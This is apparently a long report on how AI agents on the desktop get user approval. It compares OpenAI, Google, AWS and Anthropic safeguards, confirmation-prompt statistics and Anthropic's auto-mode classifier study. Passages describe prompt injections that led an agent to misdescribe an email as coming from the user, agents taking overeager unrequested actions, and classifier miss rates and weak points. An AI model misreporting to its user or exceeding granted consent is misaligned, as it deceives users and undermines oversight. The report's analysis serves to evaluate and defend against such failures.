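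A dated record of each change to a switch, with the text the user saw when making it, would have settled most of the argument. Muse's explanation could not replace such a record. An operator who wants to know what an agent can access should check the system settings instead of asking the agent.

Aten's co-host had no setting to control this access. Fortune reports that the privacy company Proton raised the same concern about ChatGPT's Messages link, which can expose the messages of people who have never used ChatGPT. Apple also mentioned this risk in its October announcement, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026). An operator can't consent on behalf of everyone who has written to them, which is a reason to leave messages out of an agent's first permissions, even if the operator is happy to share their own messages.

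### The complaint that platform owners block rivals

Apple decides how hard it is for another company's agent to control a Mac, and it is also building such an agent. The Tech Portal, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple is recruiting a manager for "general-purpose computer-use agents" and could launch an agent as soon as the end of 2027. Some AI companies and users see the new screens in macOS 27.3 as an attempt to slow competitors until then.

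Apple's stated reason is that users should understand the risks before granting such access, and that these risks will grow as agents become more autonomous. Its controls are consistent with this reason because they apply to any program that asks for the permissions, still let owners grant everything, and now let careful users limit access to particular folders and applications. The Muse dispute had also just shown how badly a user and a developer can disagree about what the user has permitted.

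The complaint also has some support. According to TecnoAndroid, the release that adds new warnings for ChatGPT and Claude also lets Apple's Siri AI manage files and folders directly and take more complex actions in Messages. Apple has blocked rivals from its messaging service before. Gurman recalls that it shut down Beeper Mini, which helped bring iMessage to Android phones. The US Justice Department is already suing Apple, partly for blocking third-party access to features and hardware.

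Apple may have both motives, and the warnings can be accurate even if they also help its business. A fairer test is whether Apple's own agent will have to pass through the same screens for the same access. Apple could reply that Mac owners already trust it with the operating system, so its agent would not expose their data to another company. This is a reasonable argument about confidentiality, but it does not address prompt injection or mistakes. Apple's agent could also misread a folder name and delete the wrong files.

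A platform owner can apply such a gate to its own products. In Microsoft's preview, Windows asks the user before even Microsoft's own Copilot can open the six folders.

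## Approval before an action is carried out

An operator who gives an agent access to a mail program has not yet agreed to any particular email. That decision comes while the agent is working, usually through a confirmation prompt. The agent prepares an action, stops just before it takes effect, shows the user what will happen, and continues only if the user approves. In a workplace, the employee using the agent answers on the operator's behalf, and the operator can reserve some decisions, such as payments above a certain amount, for a manager.

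Developers also keep people involved in four other ways:

- Plan approval: the user agrees to a task or a list of steps before the agent starts. For example, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that its Gemini Spark agent asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing.
- Live supervision: the user watches the agent work and can stop it.
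- Handover: the agent stops and the user does the step personally.
- Refusal: the agent does not do the step, even if the user asks for it.

These arrangements differ most when the user is away from the computer. The agent waits for the user to return after a confirmation prompt or a handover, but keeps going under an approved plan or ordinary live supervision.

### OpenAI's Operator in 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own browser, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) describes five safeguards, including a takeover mode in which the user typed in login and payment details and the agent took no screenshots of them. The agent was also supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It declined some tasks, including banking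 transactions and decisions about job applications.

On sensitive sites such as email, OpenAI's watch mode required the user to supervise the agent, which paused if the user became inactive or left the page. A separate model monitored the screen and paused the task if it detected a possible prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, the agent without these safeguards made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and an incorrect food order.

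OpenAI then tested confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It measured recall:

Recall = (cases where the agent asked) / (cases where it should have asked)

On average, OpenAI's agent asked for approval before 92% of risky actions. That is a good rate for a single action, but a long job may contain several. If an agent has a 92% chance of asking before each of five risky actions, and the chances are independent, it asks before all five only about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). OpenAI did not report how often the agent asked unnecessarily.

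OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, without explaining the calculation. This is so close to the recall figure that OpenAI may have assumed users catch nearly every mistake a prompt shows them. The test measured only whether the agent asked for confirmation, and people often approve prompts without noticing the danger.

OpenAI tested the other safeguards separately. The agent declined 94% of the high-risk tasks in a synthetic set. The monitor caught 76 of 77 prompt injections from sessions in which testers tried to defeat the safeguards. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After one session uncovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The speed is encouraging, but the 99% mostly measures recall on attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

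In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind the product with a version of its o3 model and left the monitor unchanged. When OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test, the agent asked before 94% of risky actions, including every financial transaction. By the same calculation as before, the chance of asking before all five risky actions rises to about 73%. Unnecessary refusals fell from 30% to 13%. The model's susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario in a test of only 31.

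OpenAI merged the product into ChatGPT agent that July. The model itself determined when to request confirmation, so if it misjudged an action, it could also fail to request confirmation for it. Better training could reduce this weakness but not remove it.

### OpenAI's current guidance

OpenAI now tells developers to enforce approval in the program that surrounds the model. The model can request an action, but OpenAI says the request "is not user permission". The surrounding program has to decide whether to execute the action, pause for approval or hand control to the user.

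The guidance sets three levels of consent:

- The user must take over for the final step of changing a password, and for getting past a browser's security warning or a website's paywall.
- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, makes a payment, sends or submits something on the user's behalf, changes who can access an account or file, installs software, changes system settings, solves a CAPTCHA or takes an action involving medical care.
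- Explicit permission in the user's original request can be enough for signing in to a site the user named, uploading, moving or renaming files, or sending specific sensitive data for a specific purpose.

Some of these rules are looser than those of OpenAI's Operator, which asked the user to take over for logins and CAPTCHAs. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI wrote the newer rules for other companies' products. Uploads also seem out of place in the most permissive group, since an uploaded file can be as hard to take back as a sent email. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring narrow, specific consent for any upload of sensitive data.

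OpenAI wants the agent to make as much safe progress as it can and ask for approval immediately before the risky action, rather than at the start of the task, so that the user can see the actual recipient, price or file. If the model returns several actions at once, the program should stop before the first one that needs approval. If the user declines, the program must report to the model which actions ran and which didn't, so that the model doesn't continue as if the declined step had succeeded.

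Scripts are harder to approve because few users can read Python well enough to find the line that sends an email. OpenAI's sample code prints each script and waits for the user to type "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and tells developers to build the checks into the functions that the script calls. A script could then fill in ten fields without approval, but its "send" function would pause for it. This works only if the script cannot bypass that function by clicking "Send" on the screen.

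### Google's pauses and AWS's tiers

In Google's interface for developers, the model can mark an action as requiring confirmation, such as accepting a cookie banner, and Google then requires the developer's program to ask the user. If the model doesn't mark an action, the program may treat it as allowed. A program that enforces every mark can therefore still carry out a payment that the model failed to mark. According to a newer version of Google's guide, developers can adjust the built-in safety categories and override them.

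Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November 2026. According to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026), users choose which applications Gemini can access, pause it at any time, watch a live preview and approve "key actions" in advance. Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that Gemini pauses for logins, payments and sensitive actions.

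Gemini works in a background window so that the user can type or take a call while it runs. This weakens live supervision, because a user on a call is probably not watching the preview. Watch mode in OpenAI's Operator would have paused then. On a Mac, the user therefore depends more on Gemini pausing at the right actions, and Google's announcement does not define a "key action".

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, written for companies that run many kinds of agent, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself. It also carries out medium-risk actions, but the system notifies the operator. The agent waits for explicit approval before taking high-risk or irreversible actions.

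The middle tier is a form of supervision, since it informs the operator about an action but doesn't let them veto it. It suits actions that the operator can correct after reading the message. For example, if the agent moves a shared file to the wrong folder, the operator can move it back.

AWS enforces the tiers at a gateway, which checks each request before the agent can act. This works better for named operations than for clicks at screen coordinates. Before a request reaches a person, an automated review filters out anything that breaks a fixed policy. If that person does not answer in time, the system passes the request to someone else or falls back to a safe default. The system also logs who decided, when and why, which would be useful after an incident, particularly when several employees can approve the same agent's actions.

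### Booking and paying for a trip

The table shows where each policy would stop an agent asked to book a flight from Madrid to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for at most €400, email the itinerary to a colleague and add the trip to a private calendar. Gemini in Chrome has more detailed published rules than Gemini for Mac, although Google promises only that it "aims to" ask for confirmation. AWS lets each company decide which actions need approval, so the last column shows one reasonable version.

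| Step | OpenAI's Operator, 2025 | OpenAI's current guidance | Gemini in Chrome | AWS tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Continues | Continues | Continues | Act |
| Sign in to the airline's site | User takes over | Continues if the request allowed it | Asks to use the saved password | Notify |
| Enter the passport number | User probably takes over | Asks, unless the request covered it | Asks before submitting the form | Approve |
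| Accept the fare conditions | Unclear | Probably asks | User takes over | Approve |
| Pay | User enters card details, then confirms | Asks | User takes over | Approve |
| Email the itinerary | Asks, and the user must be watching | Asks | Asks | Approve |
| Add the trip to the calendar | Unclear | Continues | Asks | Act |

Gemini for Mac would pause at the login and the payment. It may also pause at the passport number, depending on what Google counts as sensitive.

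The policies all involve the user in the payment, but in different ways. When the user takes over in Chrome, they see the airline's own checkout page and press the button themselves. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent can press the button after the user approves its description of the purchase. Taking over requires more effort, but the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent must ask for confirmation at the time of each payment, even if the user's original request included "and don't ask me again". This could become tiresome for someone who books ten trips a month. Letting the agent pay for anything under €200 without asking would solve the problem, but that is a standing permission and should go through the gate for expanding the agent's rights.

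The order of the prompts also matters. If the user approves a non-refundable flight, then declines the hotel because it turns out to cost €500, they have a ticket and nowhere to stay. The agent should bring both bookings to the final page before asking the user to approve either. OpenAI allows one prompt to cover several actions if they are all imminent and well defined, as these would be.

### What a prompt should state

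"Should I complete the booking?" does not give the user enough information to decide. A usable prompt for the flight payment would state four things:

- Target: one seat on the 08:40 flight from Madrid to Lisbon on 14 March, bought on the airline's own website.
- Effect: the airline charges €164 to the card ending in 4417.
- Data leaving: the card details go to the airline, which already has the passport number.
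- Undoing it: the airline does not refund this fare, and changing the date costs €60.

OpenAI's guidance tells developers to explain the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the data or change in the approval prompt. For sensitive data, the prompt must also state what the agent will share, with whom and why. AWS adds the agent's reasoning and a history of what it has done so far, which helps a reviewer who has not followed the task.

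The examples in the system card for OpenAI's Operator were less complete. In one, the agent had selected all the emails under a label and asked whether it should delete them. The prompt included the label's name but not how many emails there were or whether the user could recover them. The user could look at the screen, but a screenshot of a mailbox may show only the first page.

An approval prompt can also be detailed and wrong. In another example from OpenAI's system card, the agent responded to a prompt injection in an email by telling the user that the email was "from you", describing a survey as one "that you requested me to complete" and asking whether to proceed. OpenAI presents this as a successful defence because the agent asked before opening the link, but a user who trusted the description might well have said yes.

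The surrounding program should fill in the important details in an approval request itself where it can, such as the recipient's address from the email's address field or the price from the checkout page. If the model has confused two people called Maria, its own summary will probably repeat the mistake, but the actual address gives the user a chance to notice it. This is harder when the program has only a screenshot, since it may need another model to read the details.

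### Unclear and outdated approvals

OpenAI treats a request such as "clean up my files" as a genuine instruction because it comes from the user, but it remains unclear which files the user wants to keep. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent needs confirmation before it deletes anything, and before it moves or renames files unless the request clearly allowed it. The agent can safely begin by reading the folder and preparing a list. It can then ask once for approval, for example to move 212 named files into folders by year and delete 38 duplicates.

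Users are unlikely to read 250 file names carefully, so the agent should list the deletions first and let the user approve the moves separately. Moving the duplicates to a holding folder instead of deleting them would be safer still. Gemini for Mac backs up the files it touches, but TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* reports that it removes the copies when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours. A user who notices a missing file the following week could not restore it from those backups.

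An agent can also wrongly treat approval for one action as approval for another. Suppose the user approved giving their passport number to the airline, and the hotel's form then asks for it too. The user agreed to only one recipient and one purpose, but the agent might fill it in anyway because it already has the number and the hotel is part of the same trip. The program can prevent this by storing the data, recipient and purpose with each approval, and letting the agent use each approval only once. The user then gets a separate prompt for the hotel, unless the original request clearly covered both bookings.

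The same rule applies if the airline adds travel insurance at checkout. The user approved a €164 ticket, and a €189 total is a different purchase even though it is within the €400 budget.

Some websites save a form as the user types. If an agent enters a passport number on an airline's site and only then asks whether to submit it, the airline may already have it. To prevent this, OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, so the agent has to ask before it starts typing the data. OpenAI treats opening a web address that contains sensitive data the same way, because loading the page sends the data.

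OpenAI's typing rule does not cover ordinary text in a shared document, where colleagues may see each word as the agent types it. A draft criticism of a supplier, for example, could be embarrassing even if it contains no sensitive data. The agent can write the text in the chat first and paste it into the document after the user approves it. A switch on a settings page may also take effect immediately, so the agent has to ask before changing it.

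A screen can also change before the program carries out an approved action. The airline might raise the fare from €164 to €189 while the user is reading the prompt, without moving the "Pay" button. The parcel-pickup program from OpenAI, which rechecks only the button's position, would not detect the new price. For a payment, the program also has to compare the current price, seller and item with those in the prompt, and ask again if any has changed.

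Another of OpenAI's sample programs, which makes visitor badges, comes closer. It lets the agent type only the approved name, and after the agent clicks "Create badge", it checks that the finished badge shows that name. Checking after the click works for a badge because someone can print another one, but a program that buys a non-refundable ticket has to check before the click.

Approval requests should also expire. A user who answers two hours later may be agreeing to a fare that no longer exists, so the agent should reload the page and ask again. If the user never answers, the safe default is usually not to buy. The user may then face a higher fare later, so the prompt should state how long the offer lasts.

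## Whether human approval catches dangerous actions

A clear prompt helps only if the person reading it notices when something is wrong. In 2026, Anthropic tested how often people notice and compared them with its auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of a person.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

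The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap. It is less clear how far the result applies outside the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone whose own photos were in the folder would probably read a deletion command more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual.

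The study also tested programming rather than desktop work. People may catch more dangerous actions with a good desktop prompt, because "Pay €164 to the airline" is easier to read than a line of shell code. They may also catch fewer, because a desktop agent's description of its next click can be vague or wrong.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It published the result while making auto mode the default, and it promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the finding. A replication by researchers without that interest would be stronger evidence than another study from Anthropic.

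### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands. That is a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone and 13.6% for a person alone.

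The person adds so little partly because people and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. People caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed (about 5%). If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

These numbers describe people who had to answer every prompt. People who saw only one or two prompts a day might catch far more dangerous actions, or they might catch fewer if they assumed that the classifier had already checked everything. The experiment did not test infrequent prompts, so the extra 0.6 percentage points apply to routine approval and may not hold for rare, well-prepared decisions.

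### Approving out of habit

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Anthropic believes many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't prove this, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 99.9% were safe.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan arrives before the work starts and is written in ordinary language, so users have an obvious chance to ask for something different. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or method, so the figure shows that people read plans but not that they spot dangerous steps.

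Users' settings also suggest that many people are tired of permission prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules permit a whole programming language, such as Python, and so in practice permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so auto mode would have no review to replace in those sessions.

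Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested it. A severity of 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

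Unlike the experiment, this comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may contain more of the work that can go badly wrong. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so neither estimates how often an ordinary session causes harm. The data gives no sign that manual approval was safer, but it cannot show that switching to auto mode would have cut harm by more than half.

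### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. In the version that Anthropic described in March, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the user's project, without any review. It also follows the user's own permission rules, except for those broad enough to let any command through. Everything else goes through these steps:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action, or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain a prompt injection.
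2. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

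A separate scan looks for prompt injections in whatever the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds one.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable, because people would go back to turning the checks off if a filter stopped one harmless action in twelve. But it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

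In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to a program, and the agent tried to overwrite the program's shared history. The request was about the same piece of work but did not cover that action. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

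Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. People who know the project can therefore catch dangerous actions, though the study does not show how many others they approved. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether code was being sent to a public or private destination. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across all the attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This is encouraging, but Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so the result does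 not show how often the classifier now misses honest misunderstandings.

The return to manual approval after repeated blocks is a weak point. Human reviewers, who caught 13.6% in the experiment, take over the sessions in which the agent has most persistently tried something the classifier considers dangerous. They may well be more alert, because an unexpected prompt after a run of blocks is a warning. But many blocks will be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the March error rates apply, 10,000 actions would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. People who keep seeing mistaken blocks may get used to overruling the classifier.

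### Whether auto mode covers the desktop

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Its documentation gives mixed evidence on whether this includes Claude clicking and typing on the user's own desktop.

In late October, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warned that computer use works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". By 24 November, *Get started with Claude Cowork* stated that when Claude uses a browser or the user's computer, the automated check that reviews its actions can see the latest screenshot. The same page says auto mode applies to connectors, plugins, the built-in browser, Claude in Chrome, and some Cowork actions such as fetching websites, but it does not list desktop control.

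The sentence about screenshots makes sense only if some automated check reviews desktop actions, so auto mode probably covers the desktop at least partly, and the list is probably incomplete. Until Anthropic confirms this, an operator would be unwise to rely on the check. As of mid-November, Anthropic still had Claude ask before using each application, and scanned for prompt injection. Desktop control was then available only on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, so most employers did not yet face the question.

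Even if auto mode fully covers the desktop, its error rates there may be very different, since Anthropic states that the August results are specifically for Claude Code. A shell command can be understood from its text, but checking a click at x = 405, y = 157 requires a screenshot, which may contain a planted instruction. The March classifier avoided that danger because it never received what the agent had read. When Anthropic did include that material, along with the agent's own messages, the classifier also performed worse on overeager actions.

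The published test closest to desktop work involved a browser. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, some of them on web pages that the agent operated through screenshots. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off.

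The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated review can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when its Codex agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review. OpenAI has since updated that review, and the test did not include the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

If people catch only some errors, an operator needs a way to decide which actions still deserve a prompt. Asking pays when

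d × p × L > c

where d is the chance that the person catches an error, p is the chance that the action is an error, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake, each mistake costs $2,000, and each approval prompt costs $0.10, or ten seconds of an operator's time at $36 an hour. Without prompts, the expected loss is $2 per action (p × L). Prompting before every action breaks even if the operator catches 5% of mistakes (d = $0.10 / $2).

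| Person answering | d | Expected saving per prompt | Saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $0.34 | $0.24 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $0.27 | $0.17 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.10 | $0.00 |

The prices are invented, so the tired tester falls exactly at the break-even point only by coincidence. But the table shows that a prompt can be worthwhile even when people miss most errors, provided a mistake is expensive. A 13.6% catch rate is poor protection for any single action, but it is better than nothing if asking costs ten cents.

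It also shows the problem with asking for approval of every action. Each unnecessary prompt costs ten cents and may also lower d for later prompts. If the chance of an error is still one in 1,000, and 50 trivial prompts cut a person's catch rate from 17% to 5% just before a $200,000 bank transfer, those prompts add $24 to the expected loss on the transfer. A developer who considers each prompt separately will overlook this cost.

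Approval prompts are worth less behind a classifier, which removes most of the errors before the person sees them. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 6 commands out of 1,053 that auto mode had allowed. With the same error rate and cost of asking, adding a prompt behind auto mode would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about $17,500. That threshold applies to people as inattentive as the testers. Someone who receives one clear prompt a week may catch a much larger share, which would lower the threshold.

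For the expenses job, the rule suggests letting the agent copy figures without asking and prompting the user only when it is about to submit the claim. A €3 parking fee would not justify a prompt at any plausible catch rate unless the agent was likely to pay it many times. An unclear request, such as "clean up my files", can justify a prompt for an action that would do less harm, because p is higher.

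Estimating these numbers is the difficult part. A developer can estimate p from its logs, while the operator usually has a better idea of L. An employer could measure d by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally showing staff a harmless prompt that contains an obviously wrong action. It should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests, because that is fairer to them and because the warning may make them read more carefully.

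Expected losses in dollars also leave out who bears a loss and whether they can survive it. The person who saves ten seconds by skipping a prompt may not be the one whose medical letter goes to a stranger. An action that could bankrupt a small business can deserve a prompt even when the average saving is less than the cost, because a bankrupt business can't average the loss over later actions. The rule works best for frequent, moderate mistakes that the operator would pay for.

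### Approving less and interrupting more

Users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

More experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its own next stop. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

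That is plausible, but the data fits other explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. They may also interrupt more because they give it harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without stepping in.

People also interrupt mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions suggest that people were paying attention to the work, but they do not show how many harmful actions people stopped. The August experiment compared approvals with a known set of dangerous actions, but this study made no such comparison for interruptions.

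Watching an agent works much better when its actions can be undone. A user can interrupt an agent that is sorting 400 files into the wrong folders and move them back. On the desktop, Anthropic lets the user press Escape to stop Claude immediately, but this can't recall an email Claude has already sent. Long turns are also harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

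Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the user is busy, but only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Only 0.8% of agent actions on Anthropic's developer platform appeared irreversible in the study. If agents asked only before those, a person would face about eight prompts in every 1,000 actions, which may be few enough for each to get proper attention. Claude itself classified the nearly one million separate actions behind this figure. About half were in software engineering, so a desktop agent that sends messages and books travel would probably need to ask more often. The figure still supports Anthropic's recommendation, reported by The Decoder, that rules should not require a person to approve every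 action.

### Approving a policy instead of an action

In auto mode, the operator approves a policy instead of each command, and a classifier applies that policy. This can still be operator approval, in the form of a standing permission. Similarly, a manager who lets staff buy office supplies up to a set amount has approved those purchases without seeing each order.

People may also judge better when they approve a policy instead of single commands, because users reject plans far more often than single commands and choosing a policy is closer to judging a plan. An operator who spends ten minutes deciding which folders, websites and recipients the agent may use can decide more carefully than one who answers 200 prompts in an afternoon. Claude Code lets operators adjust the list of trusted services, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an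 outside service, fall under rules that the classifier should never override.

The comparison with office supplies works less well for applying the policy, because "block anything the user has not authorised" needs interpretation every time, unlike a €50 spending limit. In March, the classifier's typical mistake was to infer consent the user had not given. It has to make the same judgement on the operator's behalf, so auto mode's main technical weakness is also the main objection to calling its decisions approved. An operator can reduce the problem by replacing general rules with specific ones, for instance by naming the three people the agent may send the expenses report to.

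The policy can also change after the operator accepts it. Anthropic updates the classifier and its default rules, usually improving them, so the same setting may later allow different actions. A substantial update calls for a new review, just as a new version of the agent's main model does.

A default setting is a weaker form of consent than an explicit choice. In the new Claude apps, conversations start in the default mode if the user has never chosen one, and on several plans that default is becoming auto mode. Users who overlooked the notice may be safer than they were with prompts, if the August results carry over, but they have not explicitly agreed to anything. Anthropic could get real approval by adding one screen at the first session, where users choose a mode and see how often the check misses dangerous actions.

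At work, the employer needs to choose between manual and automatic approval. Enterprise plans mostly still begin in manual mode, and an administrator can remove automatic approval from the list of modes. If the administrator leaves it available, members can switch modes within any session, so an employee can override the employer's decision in the middle of a task. Under Anthropic's safety guidance, users are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including on the desktop, so an employer should at least know which policy was in force when something went wrong.

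Developers have disagreed about how far to take automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later, the company made it the default. Hall recalls in 9to5Mac that OpenAI at one point opted out of automatic approval for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution.

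A sensible policy leaves some decisions to a person. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, uses auto mode for all of his own coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's work, because other people have to live with the result. The same reason would apply to a desktop agent. Anthropic also advises manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools, and tasks where mistakes would be hard to undo, and Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes a file.

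In Cowork, a user can set a connector's tool, such as one that sends email, to "Always ask", and Claude will then request approval every time. But the user's answer replaces the classifier's automated check for that tool, which the 1,053-tester study suggests is the wrong choice. A user who asks to see every outgoing email wants more protection, and would get it if the classifier checked each message first and showed any objection in the approval prompt.

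## Reversible actions: what can be undone, by whom and until when

People miss many of the mistakes that approval prompts show them, so an operator also needs to know which actions someone can undo. How easily someone can undo an action often depends on how much time has passed. A user who moves a receipt to the trash can get it back that afternoon with two clicks. A month later, after the computer has emptied the trash, the user may need a backup.

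Whether an action is reversible depends on four things:

- Effects: which consequences of the action someone has to undo.
- Person: who can undo them with the access they already have.
- Cost: how much time, money and lost work the undoing may take.
- Deadline: when the chance to undo them ends.

An action is reversible if a named person can undo all the effects that matter, with a stated amount of effort and before a stated deadline. If an agent moves a receipt to the trash, for example, the user can return the file to its folder with a minute's work until the trash is next emptied. If a policy allows "reversible actions" without specifying the effects, person, effort and deadline, the agent or its developer has to guess them.

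Cost is the hardest limit on reversibility to set in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive. Only the operator can decide how much is too much. A €60 fee for changing a flight is minor for a company but may be more than a student can afford.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person undoing the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. They sort the tools that agents can call into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. Their draft register lists 203 tools that have some effect, and they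 label 115 of these irreversible.

These labels are uncertain. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75, and 67 were stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which is a good reason to write those assumptions down for each action.

### Restoring, compensating, containing and deferring

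Some actions can be undone by restoring the earlier state. The program around the agent can copy a file just before the agent changes it, as the security design *Parallax* (2026) does before each deletion or overwrite. Version history keeps older versions of a document, and a trash folder keeps deleted files. But an agent that deletes a file from a terminal usually bypasses the trash.

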